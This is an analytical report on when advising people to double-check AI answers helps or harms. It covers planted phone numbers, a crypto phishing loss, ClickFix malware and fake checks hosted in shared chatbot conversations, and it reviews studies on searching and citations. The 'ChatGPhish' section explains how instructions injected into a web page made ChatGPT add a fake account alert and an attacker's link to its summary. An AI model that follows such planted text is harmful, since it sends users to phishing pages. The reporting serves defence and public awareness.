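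Many wrong numbers have nothing to do with fraud. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a test in which the marketing agency put 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", to seven AI search tools. Of the numbers they gave, 36% were wrong, but a wrong number may simply be out of date or belong to somebody else. Seer had first asked six AI models for its own number, and four gave one, but only one of those was right.

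The phone cases apply more directly to invitations to verify than the shopping tests do. An assistant that says "search for the bank's fraud number and call it" is telling the user to run the same kind of search that Rivlin ran.

### The fake Sceptre site

The largest reported loss was in cryptocurrency. Dexter (2026), in *Пользователь потерял 2 миллиона долларов из-за фишинговой ссылки, которую дал ChatGPT*, reports that on June 12, 2026, an investor known as Alex asked ChatGPT in Russian where to exchange one token, sFLR, for another, WFLR. By Alex's account, the results included a link to a site that looked like Sceptre, a genuine service for such tokens. Alex connected a cryptocurrency wallet to the site and signed an unlimited approval, which allows a program to move a given token out of the wallet without further permission. Within seconds, the attacker took about 1.9 million FXRP tokens,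 then worth about $2.1 million.

A blockchain investigator called VAL traced part of the stolen money through several wallets and estimated that the attackers had taken more than $2.2 million in all. The link to ChatGPT is much less certain because it rests on Alex's account. VAL later asked ChatGPT the question in several languages and never got the phishing link, as InternetUA's *Користувач втратив $2,1 млн після фішингового посилання з відповіді ChatGPT* (2026) also reports. Nobody has established how the site got into ChatGPT's answer, if it did.

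VAL's failure to reproduce the link is only weak evidence against the story, because assistants give different answers to the same question, and a phishing site may have closed or dropped out of the search results by the time someone investigates. РАПСИ's *МВД рассказало о хищении 180 млн руб из-за выданного ChatGPT сайта мошенников* (2026) reports that Russia's interior ministry repeated the story in September. This adds little support, because the ministry offered no separate evidence and said that the investor had connected the wallet to the chatbot, which doesn't match the other accounts.

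The account is plausible, since smaller losses of the same kind go back to the first weeks of ChatGPT's search feature. Luo and colleagues mention a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after running code from ChatGPT Search that sent their private key to a fake service. They also reproduced the mechanism by publishing documentation for an invented trading platform, with sample code that sent the user's secret key to the platform's operator. Perplexity passed the code on with all eight models they tried and told users where to insert their keys.

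Cryptocurrency also leaves very little time to check after paying. A shopper who pays by card and then becomes suspicious can still call the card company, but Alex had only a few seconds to act. Other fraudsters later wrote offering to recover the money for a fee.

### When a second search helps

For a phone number, the obvious way to double-check is to search again. Whether that helps depends on what the user searches for.

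The simplest way to check a company's phone number is to search for it again and see whether the same one comes up. This is also the weakest check, because the second search may draw on the same misleading pages as the first. Tech Digest points out that scammers were pushing fake numbers into ordinary search results for years before AI summaries existed, so scrolling past the summary doesn't necessarily help.

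A second search reduces the risk only if it is less likely to repeat a planted number than a genuine one. Suppose, for illustration, that fraudsters planted 2 of every 100 numbers an assistant gives for a certain kind of company, and that a second search repeats a genuine number 90% of the time. If it also repeats a planted number 90% of the time, a number that comes up twice still has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, even though the user now feels more confident in it. If the second search draws on different pages and repeats a planted number only 10% of the time, a match cuts the risk to about 0.2%.

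A mismatch is more useful as a warning, but the user can't tell from it which number is right. If Seer's 36% is even roughly right, mismatches will be common and most will have innocent causes. Users who see them often may start to ignore them.

Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* suggests copying the number into a search engine and looking for scam reports. This can work well because the reports come from earlier victims, whom the fraudster doesn't control. Complaints are a good reason not to call, but finding none doesn't show that the number is safe, since it may just be new. Blocklists have the same weakness with new domains. The search may also turn up pages where the fraudster planted the number beside the company's name, which an anxious user could easily mistake for confirmation.

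It is safer to use a search to find the company's own website and take the number from there. Tom's Guide also recommends this, as does Make Tech Easier's *How to Avoid Fake Phone Number Scams in AI Overviews*, which tells users to skip the AI summary and look for the official site among the first few ordinary results. A fraudster who has planted a number on forums and directories doesn't control the company's website, so checking there is much closer to independent verification. Tom's Guide overstates this by saying it "guarantees" verified information, because the user still has to recognise the right site and could mistake an imitation for it, as the fake Wells Fargo and Kohl's sites show. Many customers of a large bank can avoid that problem by typing in an address they already know, but fewer customers of a small lender could do so.

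An assistant that tells a user to look up a company's phone number assumes that the company has one. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service, who called a number from an AI Overview. The person who answered asked the customer to share their screen and accept a payment request. The customer later learned that Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat and has no phone number. Any number from a second search would also have been false, even if it matched the first.

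The same thing can happen with an email address. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes how a writer for the New Zealand consumer organisation used Google to check an email that appeared to come from Google. The AI-generated answer treated the email as legitimate, with small print at the bottom saying that AI responses may include mistakes. The writer then emailed Google's media contact, who quickly confirmed that the sender's address wasn't Google's. This independent check worked, but most people who receive such an email can't ask Google's press office.

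## Attacks that pose as a check

Some criminals invent the check themselves instead of intercepting one that somebody else suggested, as in the cases so far. They publish a page on which visitors must prove they are human, repair a fault or confirm a new login, and anyone who follows the steps installs malware or gives away a password.

### The fake human-verification page

Most people who use the web have ticked a box or picked out pictures of traffic lights to show that they aren't a program. Google and Cloudflare supply many of these tests, known as CAPTCHAs. An attack called ClickFix imitates the tests and, according to the Center for Internet Security's *ClickFix* (2025), exploits people's familiarity with such prompts.

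Microsoft (2025) first saw the technique in emails sent between March and June 2024. People reach the fake page through a phishing email, a malicious advert or a legitimate website that attackers have broken into. When they tick a "Verify you are human" box, a spinner appears and code on the page copies a command to their clipboard. The page then shows instructions for pasting the text into a system window and running it. Visitors who follow them run a command they never chose to copy and probably haven't read. The command fetches malware, often a program that steals passwords or one that lets the attacker control the computer remotely.

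Some versions fake an error instead of a test. Early pages imitated a browser crash or a Word document that wouldn't open, with a button labelled "How to fix". *ClickFix Gets Creative*, from the security company Huntress, describes a newer version that fills the screen with a fake Windows update. A real CAPTCHA runs entirely inside the browser, so a request to open another program and paste something there reveals the attack, whatever logo is on the page.

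ClickFix is now one of the most common ways to deliver malware. It accounted for 47% of the cases of attackers' first entry that Microsoft's Defender Experts team handled in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Huntress' *That "Friendly" Prompt is ClickFix* puts it at over half of all activity by loaders, which are programs that bring in other malware. Palmer (2026) reports in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* that a third security company, ReliaQuest, also ranked it first. The companies count different things and probably see more businesses than home users, so none of these figures gives an ordinary person's risk.

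### Why defences against downloads miss it

Browsers and operating systems check the files people download. ClickFix avoids those checks by getting the user to run a command that fetches the malware. Google, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands* (2026), explains that this moves the download outside the browser, so Chrome doesn't examine it. Macs had a similar gap. Gatekeeper, which checks new applications on macOS, doesn't inspect commands that a user pastes in, according to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*. Security software also struggles to tell the attack from routine maintenance, since in both cases the computer's owner runs a command.

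Warnings at the moment of pasting may help. Early ClickFix pages told people to paste commands into Windows Terminal, which warns users when they paste several lines at once. Microsoft thinks the warning put off some victims and led attackers to switch to the Run box, a Windows feature that most people have never used.

Apple and Google have since added their own warnings. Apple's warning, quoted in Malwarebytes' *New macOS security feature will alert users about possible ClickFix attacks* (2026), lists "chat agents" alongside websites and phone calls as common sources of harmful commands. Chrome began checking copied commands in October 2026, but only for people who have turned on Enhanced Protection.

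The Mac user can override Apple's general warning. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* tells people not to paste a command unless they are certain what it does and where it came from. Someone who found a command in a ChatGPT conversation could easily feel certain about where it came from without knowing what it does.

### Malware in shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations

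Attackers were already using such conversations in December 2025. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both let users publish a conversation as a page on the assistant's own site. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* describes how the attackers chose a common search, prompted the assistant until it recommended their command, published the conversation and got it to the top of Google's results. Engadget says they paid for the position, while Huntress attributes it to search poisoning.

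Huntress found the campaign while investigating an infected Mac on December 5. The owner had searched Google for how to clear disk space, and two of the top results were shared conversations, one on ChatGPT's site and one on Grok's. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation, which had neat numbered steps and assurances that the clean-up wouldn't touch personal data, and ran the command it contained.

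The command, which the user ran to free up disk space, started a script that asked for the "System Password" without the usual Apple dialog box. The script tested the password in the background and used it to take full control of the computer. The malware, Atomic macOS Stealer, is built to collect saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the contents of the Mac's own password store. If it found either of two popular wallet apps, it replaced the app with a copy that presented a fake security check, asking the owner to re-enter their seed phrase "for security reasons". A seed phrase is the list of words that restores a wallet, and anyone who has it can empty the wallet.

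Huntress got the same kind of results from several similar searches, so the problem wasn't limited to one page. But it describes one victim and doesn't estimate how many other people ran the command. Huntress distinguishes the campaign from ClickFix because users didn't have to prove they were human.

The victim wasn't checking a claim either, so applying the case to advice to verify is an inference, though a small one. An assistant that says "search for how to check whether your Mac is infected" sends the user to look for the same kind of page, where they expect to find a command to run.

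### The "Plus 5.6" case

In September 2026, attackers used a custom GPT to give people a link to a fake check within ChatGPT. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that any user can name, customize with instructions, and publish on chatgpt.com. The attackers called theirs "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an OpenAI model. Palmer (2026) explains in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that people who searched Google for "chatgpt" reached it through a sponsored result.

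Plus 5.6 replied to every message that ChatGPT was having availability problems and gave users a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a Google Sites page that imitated a Cloudflare check and told users to paste a command into Windows. The command installed software that could watch the screen, search files and record through the microphone and webcam.

Palmer reports at least 40 infections related to the campaign. Keverenge (2026) reports more carefully, in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, that Huntress connected at least 40 incidents to the Google Sites page but could confirm the custom GPT as the starting point for only two, so most of the victims may have arrived some other way. The case shows that the method works, but not that custom GPTs cause many infections. Plus 5.6 was gone by September 25, after Huntress reported it to OpenAI, and two days later researchers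 found another custom GPT from the same campaign.

### When the domain is genuine

People who worry about phishing learn to check the address bar, which can expose a copy of a bank's website because the copy has to sit on another domain. This check doesn't help on a site where the public can publish pages, because the domain name identifies who runs the site, not who wrote the page.

Attackers have used AI companies' sites in this way several times. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a shared chatgpt.com page that looked like a heavy-traffic notice and urged visitors to download an app. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a claude.ai page that imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. Visitors had searched Bing for the app, and the page led to infections at more than 29 organisations. It had more than 7,100 views before Anthropic removed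 it on July 22, according to IT Security Guru (2026). Anthropic labels all such pages as user-generated and unverified, but some visitors evidently missed or ignored the label.

| Case | What the visitor saw | Where it was | Where the visitor went next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Advice on freeing disk space | chatgpt.com and grok.com | Nowhere; the command was on the page |
| May 2026 | A notice that ChatGPT was overloaded | chatgpt.com | A download site run by the attackers |
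| July 2026 | A download page for Claude's app | claude.ai | A download site run by the attackers |
| September 2026 | A notice that ChatGPT was unavailable | chatgpt.com | A fake check on Google Sites |

Checking the address a second time would have helped in some of these cases. Securonix, another security company, says that checking the address bar on the Claude page wouldn't have saved most victims at the first step, because the deception became visible only when the download button took them to another domain. A visitor who checked again at that point might have noticed it. With Plus 5.6, the second address was also different, but it belonged to Google, so a careful person might still have accepted it. The December victim had no second address to check. The malware came from the attackers' server, whose address was encoded inside the command, where few people could have read it.

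Checking a link before clicking can fail for the same reason. In June 2025, Microsoft saw phishing emails that imitated the US Social Security Administration. The attackers routed the "Download Statement" button through a Google advertising address, so a recipient who hovered over the button, as security training recommends, wouldn't have seen the real destination.

Automatic filters have this weakness too. eWeek notes that pages on trusted domains get past simple checks of a domain's reputation. Developers who restrict an assistant's searches to approved domains would probably have the same problem if any of those domains hosted pages written by the public.

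The right domain is still good evidence that a bank's login page is genuine, because a bank doesn't normally let strangers publish pages on its website. But "make sure the address is genuine" is poor advice from an assistant when the page is a shared chat, a public document or on a free hosting service, where strangers can publish under a genuine address.

### False alerts inside a summary

Someone who doubts a web page might ask an assistant to summarise it, which lets the page affect what the assistant tells them. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text in a web page or email, and a language model treats it as an instruction even though the user only wanted the model to read it. This works because the model can't reliably distinguish such text from the user's request.

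*ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026 by the security company Permiso, demonstrates this with ChatGPT. The researchers added instructions to a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They opened the page in the Firefox browser and chose the option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT produced a normal summary, followed by a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account, with a link to an address the researchers had chosen. The notice had the same formatting as the rest of the answer, and nothing marked it as coming from the page. The trick also worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso had built.

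In another version, the answer contained a QR code. This is harder to defend against because a person who scans the code continues on their phone, without the protections in their computer's browser, including a password manager that would not have filled in a password on the wrong domain. ChatGPT also automatically loaded images from the attacker's server, which revealed the reader's IP address and when the answer appeared.

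In a false alert of this kind, the attacker writes the invitation to verify. The user reads about an unknown device, wants to know whether it is real, and has a link for finding out. The clue is that the alert appears in a summary of someone else's page, which should not contain news about the user's account.

Permiso demonstrated the attack on pages it controlled but didn't give a success rate over repeated attempts or identify any victims. eWeek's *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attack doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself.

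According to Permiso, it reported the problem through OpenAI's disclosure programme on April 29, and OpenAI replied the next day that the report didn't contain enough detail to reproduce it. Permiso sent a fuller version on May 1, which the programme first classed as "not applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The two labels are hard to reconcile, because a duplicate means somebody had already reported the problem, and presumably the programme had accepted it as a problem. Permiso published on May 29, and its timeline doesn't mention a fix, though OpenAI may have made one since.

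### Offers to recover stolen money

After a fraud, the victim wants to check whether anyone can get the money back, and recovery scammers exploit this. They look for people who have described a loss in public, or work from lists of earlier victims, and pose as investigators, lawyers or officials. They say they have located the money and ask for a fee, a tax payment or account details before releasing it. The investor in the fake Sceptre case received such offers.

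These offers can pass a quick check. The caller may know the date and amount of the loss, which suggests official access to the case, but the original fraudster also knows those details and may be the one calling. With cryptocurrency, a scammer can even show the victim where the stolen tokens went, because transfers on most blockchains are public and anyone can trace them. An accurate trace is therefore no evidence that the caller can get the tokens back.

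Searching for help is also risky for these victims. Few genuine services can reverse a cryptocurrency theft, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to advertise that they can. An assistant that tells a victim to "look for a reputable recovery service" may be sending them into a data void, a search topic with little reliable information.

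## Whether people check, and whether checking corrects them

Whether advice to verify a claim does more good than harm depends on how many people check and whether checking corrects them. A planted phone number, for example, harms only people who call it. In the largest experiments on whether checking works, which used news articles rather than AI answers, searching often made people more likely to believe something false.

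### Searching online about false news

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) describe five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. In the first, they gave 3,006 people three popular news articles each, all less than 48 hours old. They encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before deciding whether each article's central claim was true, and gave the rest no such prompt. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and an article counted as false or misleading if that was their most common verdict.

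The group encouraged to search rated false articles as true 5.7 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 19%. This implies a rise from about 30% of judgments to about 36%. The rate also rose in the other four experiments.

| Experiment | People who judged a false article | Age of the articles | Rise in the share rating it true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,748 | Up to 48 hours | 5.7 points |
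| 2 | 1,010 | Up to 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 982 | 3 to 6 months | 6.6 points |
| 4 (COVID-19 only) | 386 | Up to 72 hours | 6.7 points |
| 5 (searches recorded) | 1,072 | Up to 72 hours | 10.7 points |

In experiments 2, 3 and 4, each person judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of the people in experiment 2 who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. These three experiments had no group that judged twice without searching, so second thoughts could explain part of the change. Experiments 1 and 5 avoid this problem because they compared randomly chosen groups. The effect was largest in experiment 5, which required people to search instead of just encouraging them.

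Months later, experiment 3 reused the articles from experiment 2. Fact-checkers had had time to publish by then, but the effect was still almost as large.

Searching also raised belief in true articles by 7.2 points in experiment 1 and 15 points in experiment 5, although experiments 2 and 4 found little or no gain. If four out of five articles a person checks are true, searching would lead to about 12 more correct judgments and about 2 more mistakes per 100 articles, based on the figures from experiment 5. But someone who checks only what already looks suspicious, like the bank customer with the strange text message, will meet a much higher share of false claims.

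### How the wording of a search leads into a data void

In experiment 5, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. Aslett's team rated the sites using scores from NewsGuard, a company that assesses the reliability of news outlets. Of the people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one.

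The increase in belief was concentrated among people who got poor search results. When at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable news sites, searchers believed false articles more often than people who hadn't searched. When all the links came from very reliable sites, searchers were on average no more or less likely to believe the articles, so even good results didn't correct them. Aslett and colleagues warn that this comparison can't establish cause, because people who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

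The proposed explanation is the data void, a lack of reliable pages that match a search term. Publishers of false stories tend to use distinctive phrases and copy each other's stories, and they sometimes encourage readers to search for those phrases. Reliable outlets rarely use the same words, and fact-checkers may take weeks to respond or never respond at all. Searching for one of the phrases therefore returns mostly pages that repeat the story.

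One of the false articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches about this article, 63% of those containing "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those containing "famine" without "engineered" in front of it.

About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the gap is because searching for a headline finds the original article, but excluding that article, the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search by exact headline or web address.

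When an assistant suggests a search, it chooses the search terms for the user. If it suggests searching for a new investment scheme's name and slogan, most of the results may come from the scheme's promoters. This is an inference from Aslett's study, in which participants judged news without an assistant. Searching for the exact wording can also help, for instance when earlier victims have posted the text of a scam message with a warning.

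### Criticism and mixed results

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reexamined 765 searches about misleading articles from experiment 5. In 354 cases (46%), the searcher believed the article after searching. People who correctly rejected it had searched more times (1.82 on average, against 1.53) and had seen results from better-rated sites. Their searches also shared fewer words with the headline. Elsweiler's team concludes that the problem is how people search, not searching itself.

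That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The reanalysis covers only people who searched, so it can't show that a good search is better than none. In Aslett's own analysis, even the people with the best results did no better than those who hadn't searched. Someone who already believes an article may also be more likely to paste in the headline and stop after one attempt. In that case, the belief led to the wording, and better wording wouldn't have changed the person's mind.

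If the wording does matter, people might be able to learn better habits. Elsweiler and colleagues tested this with 200 people. Each person judged one misleading article using a search page that showed either one of four tips or no tip. The tips made no significant difference to the quality of the search results. Among people told to read all the results before writing a search, 78% identified the article as false, compared with 60% of those without a tip. People shown any of the other three tips did slightly worse than those without one, including those advised to use their own words (55%). With about 40 people in each group and no planned test of this outcome, the 78% could easily be due to chance.

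Two smaller studies had less discouraging results. *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) found that searching helped students recognise true headlines but made no detectable difference to their judgment of false ones. Since 96% had already called the false headlines false before searching, they had almost no room to improve. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that 104 people rated misleading videos less credible after searching online, with the average falling from 2.2 to 1.9 on the study's index.

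Aslett's experiment 4 was also about COVID-19 and found the opposite, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that many reliable pages had already rebutted the claims in the videos, whereas the articles in experiment 4 were at most three days old. Aslett's evidence carries more weight because it comes from more people and includes two randomised comparisons. It suggests that just telling people to "search for it" will correct few false beliefs, and may reinforce them when little reliable information exists.

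### Lateral reading

Media-literacy teachers usually recommend a more specific technique, *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. Nieman Lab describes this as opening new tabs to look for confirmation or debunking instead of scrolling further down. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, built a similar habit into a method called SIFT (stop, investigate, find, trace).

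Participants in the study by Aslett and colleagues had only limited guidance on searching, so the results don't show that a full course in lateral reading fails. Aslett and colleagues make this point and call for more tests of the method.

Lateral reading is likely to work better, because a reader who asks who runs a website will search for the publisher's name instead of the story's distinctive phrase, and so may avoid the data void around the story. But searching for a little-known publisher can lead to a data void too. The method also needs adjusting for fraud, because a fake bank site carries a real bank's name. Someone who looks up that name will find plenty of evidence that the bank is respectable, which doesn't show that the bank owns the site. To check that, they would have to investigate the domain name.

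Lateral reading also takes practice. Elsweiler's one-sentence tips failed, which suggests that an assistant can't replace a course by adding a line of search advice to its answer.

### Citations that nobody opens

A citation may reassure people even if they don't search for anything. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant wrote ten questions and typed them into a website, which sent them to ChatGPT and showed answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw random ones that the website took from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

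Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers found the relevant citations by entering ChatGPT's finished text into a Google search and attaching the top results, so even these weren't the source of the answers.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Those who checked trusted the answers less.

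People who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its sources, as Ding's team expected, so this result doesn't show that looking reduces trust. Still, the extra trust seems to have disappeared when people examined random citations. Those answers averaged 7.55, not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

A citation can make people trust an answer even if they never open the source. Ding's participants left about nine in ten cited answers unchecked, so any trust the citations added to those answers came only from seeing that a source was cited. A citation beside a planted phone number may have the same effect, but this is an inference, because the participants asked ordinary questions.

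Other research suggests that sources do help people who use them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to AI systems that give information on behalf of an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot. It reports that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably by making them easier to check, while explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. This is compatible with Ding's result, because a relevant source can expose an error to people who read it and still reassure those who don't.

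The review is most useful for separating three things that researchers often mix up: whether people doubt an answer, check it, and rely on it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the mistake. All 18 studies in the review's main table look at reliance, but only six look at checking and two at doubt. If people rely less on wrong answers in a study that doesn't look at checking, they may have checked them or just become more suspicious of everything. The review found little direct evidence from organisations' real customers, and only weak and mixed effects from general warnings that AI makes mistakes.

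It does mention one real case. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Checking the website would have exposed the mistake, but the customer had little reason to suspect that information from the airline's own chatbot differed from what was on its website.

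### How many people check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded people's behaviour directly instead of asking about it afterwards. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened Google's results for the question, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

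In all, 87% used at least one of these tools during the experiment, but that figure includes people who only asked the same chatbot again. 82 people visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, 54 did so for some, and 63 never did.

Checking depended much more on the person than on the answer. Participants were no more likely to look at web pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They looked more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject correct answers. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

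Some participants still relied too much on the chatbot even with the tools available. People with more trust in chatbots agreed with wrong answers more often, and so did people who saw a "warm" version of the chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases. Visiting more web pages didn't predict more accurate answers. This is partly because of the study's design. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results when it was wrong. A participant looking for one page that agreed with the chatbot could find it quickly and stop.

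Yazan and colleagues regard checking with the same chatbot as a form of overreliance. Such checking would be useless if the chatbot repeated itself, but it may have helped in this experiment because the researchers had prepared the wrong first answers in advance, and the chatbot could search the web before replying to later messages. People who sent more messages were somewhat more accurate, as were people who tended to consult other AI tools. But using those tools more on a particular question made no difference, so those people may just have been better at finding answers.

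The 87% probably overstates how often people check in everyday life. Most people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed had a search button in front of them and knew the researchers were recording their visits.

People also say they check a lot. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and found that 67% said they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. When asked what they always check, 68% chose facts and 52% chose numbers. The sample was young and technical, 70% were students, and people may overstate a habit that sounds responsible.

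Pyae found no detectable link between trusting chatbots and checking them (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The survey measured each with a single question. Excluding five people who gave the same response to every question changed the correlation to −0.12, which still wasn't statistically significant. Yazan's records of actual behaviour are better evidence, and they indicate that people who trust chatbots check elsewhere less.

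### How often people open the cited links

The two experiments also suggest that people rarely use the links an assistant provides. Ding's 9.8% counts answers for which someone displayed a citation's address, whether or not they opened the page. In Yazan's experiment, the chatbot's links accounted for only about 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools, even though the researchers had told it to always link to its sources. Participants overwhelmingly preferred to search for themselves, which the button made easy.

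Neither number is a click rate for everyday use, which the companies that run the assistants could calculate from their own records. But if people generally behave like Yazan's participants, what they find in their own searches matters more than the safety of the cited pages. The wording of a suggested search and the quality of its results would then be especially important.

### Checking against an AI explanation

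Some kinds of evidence make mistakes easier to spot than others. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers had put errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI.

| What people saw | Time for a correct judgment | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
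| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Acceptance counts all the answers people accepted, right or wrong, while accuracy counts the right answers they accepted and the wrong answers they rejected. Subtracting accuracy from acceptance therefore gives the wrong answers accepted minus the wrong answers rejected. With the AI explanation, that difference is 5.7 percentage points. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, people accepted a wrong answer in about 18% of cases and rejected one in about 12%, so they accepted roughly 60% of the errors.

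The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, because people who saw the AI explanation hardly ever rejected a right answer, which made up for many of the errors they missed. They were also just as confident as the others. A person checking this way would save time and have no sign that anything had gone wrong.

A second opinion from an AI instructed to find errors might be much better than the one in this experiment. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes produced arguments against them anyway. The experiment also gave people an article they could rely on, so it doesn't show what happens when the source itself is false.

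By the same calculation, people who saw passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, while those who had the full article rejected 9%. For answers that summarised several parts of the text, accuracy was highest with the full article, although its lead over the passages wasn't statistically significant.

### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

People can also ask a chatbot with web access to examine a claim they have seen elsewhere, and the evidence on this is more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test of six popular chatbots with web access, which the US public radio network ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked each chatbot about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them, using one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true for each.

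All six chatbots corrected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Across the test, they debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well using an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic".

NPR also compared how often chatbots and search engines completely failed to challenge a false story. The chatbots failed least often, followed by the search engines' first pages of results and then their AI summaries. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them, so users who rely on AI summaries may get very different help depending on where they search.

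The test was lenient toward both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, whether or not a real user would have clicked on it. A misleading chatbot answer didn't count as a complete failure if it included a useful caveat. Meta AI, for example, presented a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as genuine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

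Caulfield says that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. This fits Yazan's finding that people who sent more messages were more accurate. The AI explanations in Irons' experiment were different because the model's task was to defend an answer. Chatbots can also find evidence that many users would miss. In one of Caulfield's examples, the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish.

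Users still have reason to open the sources. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were made up.

Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and not representative of normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. NewsGuard had also already investigated all 15 stories, so the chatbots may have been able to find published rebuttals, which is a bigger problem for applying the results to scams. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Far fewer people write about a small building society's fake fraud line than about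 state propaganda, so the three-quarters figure probably overstates how often a chatbot would catch a planted phone number.

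## When to advise a check and how to word it

Checking corrects some mistakes and causes others, so an assistant shouldn't advise it automatically. It can follow a simple rule and weigh the harm a check is likely to prevent against the danger of that way of checking.

### A rule for advising a check

Suppose the assistant tells the bank customer that the text message looks genuine. Let p be the chance that this is wrong, and L the loss if the customer acts on the mistake. If there is a mistake, the check reveals it with probability d, so on average the check saves p × d × L. It also costs c in effort, plus q × H, where q is the chance that the route causes harm and H is the size of that harm. The assistant should advise a check by a given route when

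p × d × L > c + q × H

Here is the bank case with invented figures. The check reveals a mistake 80% of the time (d = 0.8), the loss from acting on the mistake (L) is $2,000, the effort of checking is valued at $2, and a harmful route costs the customer $5,000 (H). H is larger than L because someone who believes they have reached the fraud department may hand over more than someone answering a text. An open search leads to harm 1% of the time (q = 0.01). Using the number printed on the bank card leads to harm 0.01% of the time (q = 0.0001), because the customer already has the number and a fraudster can't easily change it.

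| Chance the claim is wrong | Average saving | Open search: cost | Open search: net | Card number: cost | Card number: net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $80 | $52 | $28 | $2.50 | $77.50 |
| 1% | $16 | $52 | −$36 | $2.50 | $13.50 |

Advising the user to "search for the bank's fraud number" is worthwhile only if the claim has at least a 3.25% chance of being wrong. For "call the number on your card", the threshold is about 0.16%. Both are therefore worth advising when the chance is 5%, but at 1% the search does more harm than good, while calling the number on the card still helps.

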